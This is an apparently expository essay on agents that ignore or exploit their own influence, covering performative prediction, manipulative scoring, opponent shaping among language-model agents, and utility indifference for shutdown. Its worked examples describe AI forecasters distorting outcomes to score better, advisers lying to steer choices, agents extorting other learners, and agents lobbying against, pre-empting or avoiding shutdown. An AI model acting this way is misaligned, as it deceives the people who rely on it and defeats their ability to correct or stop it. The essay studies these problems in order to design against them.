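When the model predicts 0.4, these students get help and 80% of them graduate. The retrained model predicts 0.8, so next year's students get no help and only 40% graduate. Retraining then returns the prediction to 0.4, and the cycle repeats. Every forecast is wrong by 40 percentage points, and the squared error averages 0.36. A forecast just below 0.6 would get every student help and have an average squared error of only 0.20.

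Small gradient steps reduce the error but not the harm to students. The forecast rises while students are getting help and falls while they aren't, so it hovers around 0.6. The squared error averages about 0.24, but half of the students still go without help. Perdomo and colleagues give an abstract version of this cycle. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that such jumps are common in practice because institutions often act when a prediction crosses a threshold.

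### The loss in simulations

Measuring the loss outside a simulation would be difficult because someone would have to deploy many different models and record how people responded to each. According to the survey that describes the school districts, there is no known data set of this kind, so researchers add an assumed response to real or artificial data.

The most common test uses credit records. Perdomo and colleagues used about 18,000 and assumed that applicants adjust three of ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, to look less risky. Retraining settled on a stable model within a few rounds when applicants could adjust their features only a little, but diverged when they could adjust them a lot. In a smaller version with two features, where the model had only a weak influence on the data, the stable model was close to the optimal one.

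Miller and colleagues used the same simulator to compare methods that look for the optimal model with gradient methods that look for a stable one. At ε = 0.0001, the methods that look for the optimal model were clearly more accurate, which they take as evidence that stable models are significantly worse even when influence is weak. But if they used about the same γ as Perdomo and colleagues, roughly 0.05, then by the bound above, ignoring influence could have added at most 0.00001 to the error, even with L = 10. The gradient methods may simply not have finished converging. At ε = 100, the gradient methods improved little after 10,000 samples, while the best of the other methods was only slightly less accurate than at ε = 0.0001.

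Their second test was a regression in which the model's parameters shift every outcome by the same amount. Retraining did well at ε = 0.01 and made no progress at ε = 100. They report these results as plots, but we can calculate the loss for a version with a single feature. Let the outcome be x + εθ plus noise, where x has mean 0 and variance 1. The model predicts θx, and the error is half the squared difference. Retraining gives θ = 1, which adds ε⁴/(2(1 + ε²)) to the expected error compared with the best θ. This loss is about 0.000000005 for ε = 0.01 and about 5,000 for ε = 100. The loss at ε = 100 is so large because the model has no constant term. With one, retraining would learn the shift after two rounds and lose nothing.

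Work from 2025 and 2026 confirms that the loss exists but doesn't show how large it usually is. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, study agents whose behavior changes the environment they learn in. They note that earlier methods all aimed for stable policies, which can fall short of the optimal one by a fixed amount. Their algorithm reaches the optimal policy if the objective includes a strong enough reward for varied behavior. *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2026) describes the gap between the stable and optimal points as independent of the algorithm, so a better optimizer won't close it if it still treats the data as fixed. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review, adds that the model that retraining settles on may also be unfair.

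*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) instead measures the benefit of retraining over not retraining. It uses credit records to test forecasts that give a range meant to contain the outcome 90% of the time. When applicants manipulated their features strongly, ranges calibrated before deployment contained the outcome much less often than 90% of the time. Retraining with fresh data brought the rate much closer to 90%, but the ranges had to be wider.

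Finding the optimal model has its own drawbacks, because designers have to learn how the data respond to the models they deploy. The most efficient method that Miller and colleagues tested begins by deploying randomly chosen models and observing the results. It needed only a few thousand samples in the credit simulator, whereas a general trial-and-error method had not finished after a million. But a real bank using this method would have to decide some people's loans with randomly chosen models. Optimality is also harder to check than stability, since designers can test whether a model is stable by retraining it once on the data it produces, but to confirm that it is optimal they would need to know how every other model would have done.

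### Predictors that gain from changing the world

Designers may also not want the optimal model. In the coin example, a model could reduce its error by giving false forecasts, and choosing the optimal model can have much worse effects. Miller and colleagues give an example in which outcomes match the model's predictions on average, whatever those predictions are, and vary more when the prediction is higher. Every model is then stable, but the optimal one predicts zero for everyone. If the outcomes were exam results, and students gave up when they were predicted to do badly, this model would be perfectly accurate because everyone would score zero.

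*PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) reports a similar result in simulations with credit and census data. A method that accounts for its own influence reached up to 100% accuracy when that influence was strong, by predicting a label that the prediction itself made certain. If that label were "will default", a bank's model could be perfectly accurate because it had left every customer unable to repay.

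In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) studied this problem for forecasters who report probabilities. They call a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster expects once people have seen it, which makes it a fixed point. Proper scoring rules reward honesty when forecasts don't influence the outcome, and the paper examines how far this remains true when they do.

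One of their examples is a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. If the AI publishes the probability p, the actual probability becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The honest forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, with expected squared errors of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. If the AI announces that a run is certain, the probability of a run rises to 0.946 and the expected squared error is only 0.054. An AI that maximizes its score therefore announces that a run is certain.

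A retrained predictor behaves differently because it only moves its forecast toward what it has observed. If it starts below 0.6, it settles at 0.1. Its accuracy is then 0.036 lower than if it had announced that a run was certain, but the risk of a run falls from 95% to 10%. The stop-gradient doesn't guarantee this result, because a predictor that starts above 0.6 settles at 0.9, which is also honest and nearly as bad for the bank as announcing a certain run.

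### Why better scoring rules only partly help

The bank run is a typical case. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the response f is smooth and drawn at random from a suitably broad range, an honest forecast that gives every outcome some chance almost never has the best score. Slightly exaggerating an honest forecast barely reduces accuracy, because the penalty grows with the square of the error. But the exaggeration shifts the outcome in proportion to its size, and a more predictable outcome earns a better score. Some exaggeration or understatement therefore improves the score unless the influence on the score is exactly zero at the honest forecast.

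For a yes-or-no question scored by squared error, a forecast p that maximizes the score and lies strictly between 0 and 1 satisfies

p − f(p) = α(p − ½)

where α is the change in the actual probability per unit of change in the forecast. In the coin example, 0.2 × (0.833 − 0.5) gives the overstatement of 0.067. At α = 0.5, the error can come close to 25 percentage points, with the forecaster reporting certainty about an event that has a 75% chance.

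Oesterheld and colleagues show that designers can make this error as small as they like for yes-or-no questions if they know a limit on α. The scoring rule must penalize mistakes exponentially more as the forecast rises. For example, if α is 0.5 and the designers want an error of at most one percentage point, a small mistake near a probability of two-thirds lowers the forecaster's score under this rule about 4,000 times as much as the same mistake near one half. An AI trained this way might learn very little about events with even odds. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every scoring rule this accurate has penalties this uneven.

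With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can make the worst-case error arbitrarily small. When the forecaster's influence is weak, this error is at least proportional to that influence. In about 950 simulated random problems with five outcomes and the usual quadratic rule, the distance between the reported and actual probabilities averaged 0.10 and exceeded 0.138 in a quarter of the problems. Because these problems were artificial, the results show that large errors are possible, but not how common they would be in practice.

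Influence through advice can distort forecasts in the same way. *Joint Scoring Rules* retells an example in which a decision-maker wants a project to succeed and must choose between a plan with a 50% chance of success and one with a 25% chance. If the adviser reports these chances honestly, the decision-maker chooses the first plan. If the adviser falsely gives the first plan a 20% chance, the decision-maker chooses the second, which halves the chance of success. The adviser's expected logarithmic score still improves from −0.69 to −0.56, because the second plan's outcome is easier to predict. Nobody catches the lie, because it concerns the plan that wasn't chosen and the forecast for the chosen plan is accurate.

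The same paper describes small neural networks trained to advise on a choice among eight actions. When training took into account the forecasts' effect on the choice, the networks became very accurate about the actions the decision-maker took but less accurate overall. The decision-maker's utility stopped rising early and stayed lower than under a scheme that removed the incentive to steer the choice by scoring each predictor on how much better it did than another predictor asked about the same decision. An easier decision helps both predictors equally, so neither gains by steering the choice toward one.

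### Training methods that keep or undo the stop-gradient

A stop-gradient is easy to undo by accident, because the same data and scoring rule can produce a model that ignores its own influence or one that doesn't, depending on how training uses the scores.

| Training method | What it learns from | Counts its influence? |
|---|---|---|
| Training on past events | Outcomes that the model could not affect | No |
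| Retraining, or one gradient step per batch of new data | Errors, with the outcomes held fixed | No |
| Policy gradients on live outcomes | Scores after each forecast has had its effect | Yes |
| Q-learning over possible forecasts | The average score that follows each forecast | Yes |
| Choosing between models by their results in use | Errors on the data each model produced | Yes |

In policy gradients, a form of reinforcement learning, a program tries varied forecasts, records each one's score, and makes high-scoring forecasts more likely. Treutlein and Hudson point out that this method optimizes the whole expected score, including the forecast's effect on the outcome. In the coin example at θ = 0.25, ordinary gradient descent computes a slope of zero and stops. Policy gradients would compute a slope of −0.1 and keep increasing θ until it reached 0.333. If the questions concern past events,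 forecasts can't affect the outcomes, and both methods lead to honest forecasts.

Choosing between finished models can have the same effect without any change to the training program. Suppose a company tries two models of the coin in separate cities, one with θ = 0.25 and one with θ = 0.30. The second has the lower error, 0.184 against 0.1875, so the company keeps it, although it predicts 80% when the actual chance is 76%. Population-based training, the second layer of learning in the news service that Krueger and colleagues studied, automates this selection. Bengio and colleagues rule out such selection for their predictor, though they allow later events to be used as ordinary observations in a future training run.

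Some researchers undo the stop-gradient to reach the optimal model. *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (2021) starts with ordinary gradient steps, estimates the feedback part of the gradient from how the data move, and adds this estimate to later steps. *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (2024) instead proposes adding a regularization term (a penalty or reward that depends on the parameters) to each round of retraining. For the coin, subtracting εθ² from the error makes retraining converge to the optimum, 0.333, but choosing this term requires knowing ε.

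Other methods lead to honest forecasts without an explicit stop-gradient. In no-regret learning, a forecaster tries to do nearly as well as the best forecasts would have done on the outcomes that occurred. Because the comparison takes those outcomes as given, the forecaster gets no credit for having made them easier to predict. Treutlein and Hudson prove that, under suitable conditions, a forecaster meets this goal exactly when its average prediction error shrinks to zero. They also find that a prediction market settles near an honest forecast if every trader is small. A small trader barely affects the market's published forecast and so profits mainly from being right, while a trader large enough to move it would have a reason to exaggerate.

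A predictor trained only on past events may still take its own influence into account once it is in use. *Joint Scoring Rules* warns that it might have learned to search for forecasts with high expected scores, which gives the same answers as honest prediction on past events. If the newspaper's AI had learned this, it could start announcing bank runs once people read its forecasts.

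## Learners that treat other agents as fixed

The planner who kept cutting the bus service took ridership as given. Similarly, a program that learns alongside other agents usually optimizes its behavior as if theirs were fixed, even though they are learning from what it does.

### Committing and responding

In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is the best one given what the others do. Treutlein and Hudson describe an honest forecast as a Nash equilibrium of a game between a forecaster and the beliefs its forecast produces. A Stackelberg leader instead commits to a strategy first, knowing that the other player will see it and respond.

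In *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, Conitzer (2016) compares the two in a small game that we can read as a supplier dealing with a customer. The supplier cuts corners (Up) or works carefully (Down), and the customer places a small order (Left) or a large one (Right). Each cell lists the supplier's payoff first. Conitzer uses M = 2.

| | Left: small order | Right: large order |
|---|---|---|
| Up: cut corners | 1, 1 | M + 1, 0 |
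| Down: careful work | 0, 0 | M, 1 |

A supplier that takes the order as given cuts corners, because that earns 1 more whatever the size of the order. The customer then prefers a small order, and the supplier gets 1. If the customer sees the supplier commit to careful work, the customer places a large order and the supplier gets M. The supplier therefore loses M − 1 by ignoring its influence, and this loss can be arbitrarily large. With the small order as the baseline, the supplier leaves out M when it evaluates careful work and 0 when it evaluates cutting corners, so the general bound on the loss is M, only 1 more than the actual loss.

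The supplier can do slightly better by committing to work carefully with a fixed probability. If that probability is 51%, the customer still prefers a large order, and the supplier averages M + 0.49. At exactly 50%, the customer is indifferent. A large order would then give the supplier M + 0.5, but a small one would give it only 0.5, less than it gets by ignoring its influence. More generally, *Pure or Unstable* (2026) shows that when the best commitment involves randomizing, the follower almost always has another equally good reply that harms the leader.

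Conitzer stresses that the commitment must be binding and visible to the other player. A supplier that only promises careful work has a reason to work carelessly once the order arrives, and a customer who expects this places a small order. If both choose at the same moment, the supplier can't influence the order, so it loses nothing by treating the order as fixed. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, the leader loses its advantage if checking what it did costs the other player even a small amount. A customer who is sure of careful work won't pay to check it, and a supplier that expects no check works carelessly. The advantage returns if the players are not perfectly rational.

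In some games, a player gains nothing even from a visible and binding commitment. Conitzer notes that optimal commitments and Nash strategies coincide in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) proves a related result for two-player games without ties. If the leader's best commitment is a single action, that action and the follower's reply form a Nash equilibrium. If they did not, the leader could do better by committing to play some better action rarely enough that the follower's reply stayed the same. An agent that takes the other player as given loses nothing in such a game, provided it reaches that equilibrium and not a worse one.

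### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Agents that learn from repeated games don't need to announce a commitment, because each one's behavior affects what the other learns. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) studied this in the repeated prisoner's dilemma in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. In each round, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3. A policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round.

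An ordinary or "naive" learner adjusts its policy θ₁ to raise its own expected return V₁, with the other player's policy θ₂ held constant:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ × ∂V₁/∂θ₁

where δ is the step size. This learner does count how the other player will react to a defection under θ₂. It ignores how its own behavior will change θ₂ in later training. If the other player's moves barely depend on the previous round, as is likely early in training, defecting earns about 1 more per round. Both players learn to defect, and then neither can gain by cooperating alone.

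A learner with opponent-learning awareness assumes that the other player is about to take one naive step of size η, and aims for the highest return after that step. This adds a term to its update:

δη × ∂V₁/∂θ₂ × ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂

Here ∂V₁/∂θ₂ is how much the learner would gain from a change in the other agent's policy, and ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂ is how the learner's policy changes the direction in which the other agent learns.

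In the supplier example, let x be the supplier's chance of doing careful work and y the customer's chance of placing a large order. Then V₁ = 1 − x + My for the supplier and V₂ = 1 − x − y + 2xy for the customer. For a naive supplier, the slope is −1, so it reduces x to zero. For an aware supplier, the extra term makes the slope 2Mη − 1, where η is the step size it expects the customer to use. With M = 2, it moves toward careful work if it expects η to be above 0.25. The customer learns to place large orders once x is above ½, and the supplier ends up with 2 instead of 1. If the supplier expects a smaller η, it cuts corners like a naive one.

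Foerster and colleagues report these average returns per round in the prisoner's dilemma:

| Pair | Returns |
|---|---|
| Naive and naive | −1.99 and −1.99 |
| Aware and naive | −1.28 and −1.54 |
| Aware and aware | −1.04 and −1.04 |

A naive learner therefore loses 0.71 per round if its partner is naive and 0.50 if its partner is aware. A naive learner also does better with an aware partner than with another naive one. In a separate comparison over 50 training runs, naive pairs averaged −1.98 and aware pairs −1.06. The aware learners mostly played tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the other's last move. When learners had to estimate the slopes from sampled games, aware pairs averaged −1.17.

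The method also worked in a grid game with red and blue coins, where each agent has its own color. Any coin earns 1 point, but taking a coin of the other agent's color takes 2 points from that agent. Naive learners took coins regardless of color, which earns nothing on average. About 80% of the coins that aware learners took were their own color, which gives 0.6 points per coin if both agents collect equally many. When aware learners had to infer the other agent's policy from its behavior, the share fell to about 60%, or 0.2 points per coin.

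Naive learning doesn't always lead to defection. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) derives conditions under which self-interested learners that value the future over short-term temptation come to cooperate. The naive learners that Foerster and colleagues trained valued each round at 96% of the one before, but that patience alone was not enough to make them cooperate.

### Language models that shape a learner

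The original method needs to know the other player's learning rule and looks only one step ahead. Newer methods let an agent discover by trial and error how its play affects the other's training. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, tried this with two copies of a small language model. One copy was a naive learner that updated after every 20-round game. The other, called the shaper, updated only after five games and learned from its total reward, so its training reflected how its opponent had changed. These are the average rewards per round, on a different payoff scale from the one above:

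| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the stag hunt, two players do best by hunting a stag together, but each can catch a hare alone. Pairs of naive learners settled for hares in 90% of runs, while the shaper led its opponent to hunt the stag in every run. In Chicken, where each player wants the other to swerve, the shaper went straight early in training, so its opponent learned to swerve.

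In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper cooperated just enough to keep its opponent cooperating, then gradually stopped. The opponent ended up with 0.10 per round, although it could have earned at least 1 by always defecting. The opponent treated the shaper as fixed, but that doesn't fully explain the loss, since the best reply to a player who nearly always defects is to defect. The opponent had probably become so used to cooperating that it rarely tried defecting.

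Matching pennies is a zero-sum game, and a player who picks heads or tails with equal probability can't lose on average. Nash and Stackelberg play are the same in such games, but a learner that strays from even odds and becomes predictable can still lose.

The shaper also saw a running tally of past results, but Garcia Segura and colleagues found that this extra information alone did not produce the advantage. They tested only one small model and limited it to single-word moves, so it is hard to say how easily larger models that can talk to each other would exploit one another.

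*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) found that this kind of influence can arise from ordinary training that treats other agents as part of the environment. The agents played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas, half of them against other learners and half against randomly chosen fixed strategies. They were not told which kind of opponent they faced, so they had to infer it and adapt during the game.

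Weis and colleagues then found that agents that practiced against fixed strategies learned to adapt to each opponent within a game. A new agent that trained against one of these adaptive players learned to extort it, drawing it into cooperation while keeping more of the reward for itself. When two extorters trained against each other, each pushed the other toward cooperation until both cooperated. Agents that met only other learners, or that knew whom they were facing, ended up defecting.

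The training updates in this experiment ignored any effect on the other agent's future training. But an opponent that adapts during a game responds before the reward arrives, so ordinary training still rewards an agent for steering the opponent. Designers who want agents that don't steer each other therefore can't rely on such updates alone.

Extortion led to cooperation here because both agents could do it. In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026), a central problem is still how an agent that learns only from its own reward can get others to cooperate without becoming easy to exploit.

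### When every agent tries to lead

Agents can also do worse when all of them use their influence. Conitzer's standard example of commitment is two firms that choose how much to produce. Suppose production is free and the price is 12 minus the total output.

| How the firms choose | Outputs | Price | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each takes the other's output as given | 4 and 4 | 4 | 16 and 16 |
| One leads and the other follows | 6 and 3 | 3 | 18 and 9 |
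| Both produce as leaders | 6 and 6 | 0 | 0 and 0 |

A firm earns 2 less if it ignores its influence on a rival that would follow its lead. If both firms commit to the leader's output and expect the other to give way, each earns 16 less than if both had ignored their influence. Customers benefit from the lower price, so a regulator might prefer this outcome.

A milder version of this occurred in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Foerster and colleagues paired an aware learner with a more sophisticated one that expected its partner to be aware. The pair averaged −1.14 and −1.17, slightly worse than the −1.04 that two aware learners got.

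Promises of payment can have the same effect. Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, discuss games in which players first commit to paying each other depending on the outcome. They cite Jackson and Wilkie's result that simultaneous, unlimited commitments can lead to an inefficient equilibrium even if the game had an efficient one without payments. This can happen because each player has a reason to use payments to change what the others do.

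### Many small traders

An agent that makes up a small part of a crowd often has little influence to ignore. Oesterheld and colleagues prove this for a simple prediction market. Trader n submits a forecast pₙ and has a weight wₙ, which represents its share of the capital. The market publishes the weighted average p̂, the event happens with probability f(p̂), and a proper scoring rule scores each trader's own forecast. In equilibrium,

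|pₙ − f(p̂)| ≤ wₙ × |f′(p̂)| × |g(pₙ)| / γ

Here f′ is how strongly the event responds to the published forecast. The scoring rule determines the other two quantities: g is the slope of the curve from which the rule is built, and γ is how sharply that curve bends. A trader's error is therefore at most proportional to its weight. For a yes-or-no question scored by squared error, the earlier formula for a single forecaster still holds, with the influence α (the slope of f) scaled down by wₙ:

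pₙ − f(p̂) = wₙ × α × (pₙ − ½)

In the biased-coin example, a published forecast of p gives heads a probability of 0.6 + 0.2p when the feature is +1, and the only honest forecast is 0.75. With equally weighted traders who all count their influence, the market settles as follows:

| Traders | Published forecast | Actual probability | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.833 | 0.767 | 0.067 |
| 2 | 0.786 | 0.757 | 0.029 |
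| 10 | 0.7564 | 0.7513 | 0.0051 |
| 100 | 0.7506 | 0.7501 | 0.0005 |

The loss from ignoring influence shrinks even faster, roughly with the square of the trader's weight. If everyone else forecasts 0.75, a trader of weight w who also forecasts 0.75 has an expected squared error 0.0025w²/(1 − 0.4w) above the lowest they could achieve. This excess is 0.0042 for a single trader but only 0.00000025 for one trader among 100.

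The traders as a group give up much more. If all 100 raised their forecasts to 0.833, each one's expected error would fall by 0.0042. No trader has a reason to go that far alone, and people who rely on the forecasts are better off because the forecasts stay accurate. In a crowd that faces a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would likewise keep defecting, because no one gains by cooperating alone.

The result requires every trader to be small. Suppose one trader holds half the capital and the rest are tiny. The market's forecast is then 0.768, although the actual probability is 0.754, as all the small traders forecast. Readers could use the small traders' forecasts instead, but Oesterheld and colleagues point out that if everyone did, the event might no longer respond to the market average. Even when all the traders are small, they can settle on a forecast that is honest but harmful, such as a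 90% chance of a bank run.

Traders that learn together also count as one trader. If 100 traders run copies of the same program and its owner trains it on their combined score, all the copies change their forecasts at once, so the program has as much influence as a single trader with all their capital.

Competition can limit a firm's influence over its users. *Performative Power* (2022) measures how far a firm can steer the people who use its service. A monopoly can have a lot of this power, but two firms whose services are perfect substitutes have none. A firm with little of it can't do better than ordinary learning from the data it observes.

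Even one agent among many can lose a lot by ignoring its influence if it could make itself larger. With 100 firms in the production example, each earns about 0.014 when all take the others' output as given. If one firm commits to producing 6 and the other 99 respond, that firm earns 0.36, about 25 times as much. In the prediction market, a trader can't gain influence this way because its weight is fixed.

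## Utility indifference: an agent that does not care whether it is shut down

In the repeated games, learners ignored one another's reactions because of the way they learned. Designers have deliberately tried to make agents that people may want to switch off ignore the state of their shutdown button. Almost any goal is easier to reach if the agent keeps running, so an agent that counts every effect of its actions has a reason to prevent its own shutdown. Utility indifference removes that reason by compensating the agent exactly for a shutdown, so that it has no stake in whether one happens.

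### The shutdown problem

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set out what such a design has to achieve. They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it. The makers have one utility function for normal work, U_N, and another that rewards shutting down, U_S. They want to combine the two into a function U that meets five conditions:

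1. The agent has a reason to shut down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no reason to prevent a press.
3. It has no reason to press the button itself or to get anyone else to press it.
4. It builds helpers and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise it maximizes U_N.

The obvious combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and gives a fixed reward for shutting down if someone does. Soares and colleagues prove that an agent will accept a loss to prevent a press if this reward is too low, and to cause one if it is too high. The second case can be more dangerous, because an agent that cannot reach the button might do deliberate harm so that people press it.

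A simulated car factory in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) shows how delicate the balance is. An agent runs the factory for 25 steps and can build ten cars in each. A petrol car is worth 2 and an electric car 1. After six steps, people decide to end petrol car production and press a button, after which each new petrol car is worth −2. The agent can also build nine petrol cars in a step and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press, which moves the press by 0.6 steps. Holtman varied the value of an electric car after the press.

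| Value of an electric car after the press | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Lobbies for a later press |
| 1.5 | Lobbies for a later press |
| 2 | Does not lobby |
| 2.5 | Lobbies for an earlier press |

At a value of 2, the factory earns 20 per step before and after the press, so the agent gains nothing by moving it. But designers would have to know the right figure before starting the agent. If people chose the figure when they pressed the button, the agent could lobby them about it instead. Even a correct figure can go out of date. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts out indifferent, then wins the lottery and has much more to lose from a shutdown.

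### Compensation that the agent calculates

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had the agent work out the figure itself. He imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. An AI that wants to survive would first take control of the explosives or the person. An AI that values being blown up exactly as much as a successful defection would probably not do this, since a plan without that step is simpler and less likely to fail, and so the person could still stop it.

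Let X be a random event that comes out as 1 or 0, and let u be the AI's original utility function. For every possible history h up to that event, Armstrong leaves u unchanged if X = 0 and replaces it with

u − E[u | h, X = 1] + E[u | h, X = 0]

if X = 1. The average is then the same in both cases, whatever has happened before. If the explosives almost always go off when X = 1, the AI is indifferent to them, and nobody has had to understand the rest of u. Armstrong recommended a quantum measurement for X. Its probability stays constant, and neither outcome ever becomes impossible. If the AI learned that X could not be 0, it would have to calculate the average over an empty set of outcomes, which means dividing zero by zero.

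Soares and colleagues apply a variation of this to the button. The agent takes an action a, someone presses the button or doesn't, and the agent takes a second action. The combined utility is U_N if nobody presses and U_S + f(a) if someone does, where

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

The first term pays the agent what it would have earned without a press. The second takes away what it expects to earn by shutting down. Since f(a) doesn't depend on the second action, the agent still does best by shutting down after a press. When it chooses its first action, the modified value is

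E[U | a] = E[U_N | no press, a]

The probability that the button is pressed no longer affects the agent's expected utility, so the agent will not give up anything to change it. It chooses as if nobody will ever press the button.

We can use the car factory to calculate how much an agent loses by being indifferent. We assume that each round of lobbying delays the press by one full step, and we ignore discounting. An ordinary agent lobbies in 19 of the 25 steps, which delays the press until the end, and earns 6 × 20 + 19 × 18 = 462. An indifferent agent never lobbies, switches to electric cars after the press and earns 6 × 20 + 19 × 10 = 310. The indifferent agent therefore earns 152 less, all of which would have been profit from frustrating a public decision. This loss grows without limit as the factory runs for longer.

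### Managing the news

The formula conditions on "no press", and the agent can affect what that condition implies. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent just watches, its modified value is 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the shutdown button on tails. Then no press implies heads, so the modified value rises to 10 and the agent builds the arm. This violates the third condition. Soares and colleagues compare the problem to a well-known objection to evidential decision theory, which tells people to choose the action that would be the best news. Critics say this leads people to manage the news instead of improving the outcome.

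The arm loses no value if shutdown also counts as 0, because tails was worth nothing anyway. If tails were worth 8, the agent would still build the arm, and the true value would fall from 9 to 5. Other gambles can lose far more. Suppose the agent can do a safe job worth 1,000 or buy a lottery ticket that wins 1,001 one time in a million, with an arm that presses the button whenever the ticket loses. The ticket has a modified value of 1,001 and a true value of 0.001. The agent buys it and loses almost 1,000, and with larger stakes it would lose more.

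The formula also makes the agent neglect anything that matters only after a press, such as whether its helpers will stop. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes control software for heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose a working stop command reduces the value of the project from 1,000 to 999, and machines that kept running after a shutdown would do damage worth 10,000 under U_S. The agent compares 1,000 with 999 and leaves the stop command out, which violates the fourth condition. If the chance of a press is 1%, the project's true value is 990 − 100 = 890 without the command and about 989 with it. The loss is 99 here and grows with the damage, but the agent would make the same choice even if the damage were a million times greater.

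Soares and colleagues thought the problem with the arm might be fixable if the agent imagined an intervention on the button instead of conditioning on it. The intervention would hold the button unpressed whichever way the coin landed, so the arm would no longer look like good news. They were less hopeful about the machinery. An agent that behaves exactly like a U_N maximizer until someone presses the button cannot also spend effort preparing for the press, so the fourth condition conflicts with the fifth.

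### A rare event in place of the press

Causal indifference makes progress on both problems, because it gives weight to an intervention that presses the button as well as to one that leaves it unpressed. A rare random event can simulate the two interventions, much as rare erasures show an oracle a world without readers. With a tiny probability ε, a hidden mechanism stops the button from going down, however hard anyone pushes. With the same probability, the mechanism pushes the button down by itself. Otherwise the button works normally. The agent can see the button but not the mechanism, and its utility is

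- q × U_N if the mechanism blocks the button,
- (1 − q) × U_S if the mechanism presses it,
- 0 if the button works normally.

The agent has no reason to press the button or guard it, because physical force on the button makes no difference in any case that affects its utility. With q = ½, it also installs the stop command, since half the weight is on the case where the machines have to stop. Until it sees the button, it tends to gather resources and put off important decisions, because it doesn't yet know which utility function it will serve. A q close to 1 gives a variant of utility indifference, and a q chosen to match the actual chance of a press gives Taylor's rule from the paperclip game.

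Taylor identified two problems with this design, both of which arise because the agent cares only about cases that almost never happen. In those cases the mechanism sets the button's state, so the agent acts as if that state were unrelated to what people were trying to do.

The first problem is that it accepts bad bets. Taylor gives no figures, but we can construct a bet that shows the size of the loss. Let q = ½, and assume that money counts equally under U_N and U_S. Someone offers the agent a ticket that pays 1 if the state of the button differs from what people tried to bring about. Let h be the probability that people try to press it. If the mechanism blocks the button, the ticket pays when they tried, which has probability h. If the mechanism presses the button, the ticket pays when they didn't try, which has probability 1 − h. The agent therefore values the ticket at

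½ × h + ½ × (1 − h) = ½

In reality the ticket pays only if the mechanism acts against people's wishes, so its true worth is

ε × h + ε × (1 − h) = ε

If ε is one in a million, the agent will pay 0.49 for a ticket worth 0.000001. It will also sell the opposite ticket, which is worth almost 1, for 0.51. If the tickets pay K, it loses about K/2 on each trade, so its loss grows without limit as K increases. The agent in the coin-flip game made a similar mistake when it ignored evidence about whether someone would press the button, but here anyone who notices the mistake can profit from it.

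The second problem is that the agent has a reason to stop people from resisting it when the button fails. Suppose there is a 10% chance that people will try to press the button, and that if it didn't go down they would cut the power, which would reduce the agent's utility under U_N by 100. The agent can secure its power supply beforehand at a loss of 1. Where the mechanism blocks the button, this prevents an average loss of 10. Such cases carry half the weight, so the agent counts a gain of 5 and secures the supply. In reality, with ε at one in a million, the chance that people try to press the button and the mechanism blocks it is only one in ten million, so the expected gain is 0.00001.

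By the stated measure, the agent has wasted only 1. The people who rely on it have lost more, because they no longer have a backup if the button breaks for an ordinary reason. The agent could also protect itself by persuading them in advance not to cut the power. They could remove the agent's reason to stop them by promising never to intervene after a failed press, but Taylor considered this brittle and unrealistic.

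### When the utility function is wrong

Another approach to shutdown uses no compensation. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the agent tries to maximize a person's reward but doesn't know what that reward is, so it learns from what the person does. A request to shut down is then evidence that continuing would be bad, which gives the agent its own reason to comply. Thorstad similarly argues that an emphatic request to stop should make agents in general think a catastrophe is more likely, and that most agents would want to avoid one.

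*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that this depends on the agent having a correct model of what people might want. In the paper's game, a risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the person, with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 1. The person knows the risky action's value and gives the agent orders. In 90% of games, the agent's reward function is correct. In the other 10%, a sign error makes the agent count the −50 as 54, so it takes the risky action whatever the person orders. In 5% of games, therefore, a faulty agent takes the risky action when it is worth −50 to the person. These games reduce the average by 2.5, and since no game is worth more than 2, the average is negative whatever the person orders.

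Carey then adds a shutdown option after the first move and tries several ways of making it work.

| Design | What the faulty agent does | Best average for the person |
|---|---|---|
| Agent decides whether to obey | Ignores the request | Negative |
| Programmers hard-code obedience | Shuts down | 0.9 |
| Hard-coded, but the agent can avoid the button | Avoids it | Negative |
| As above, with a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, as does a working agent | 0 |
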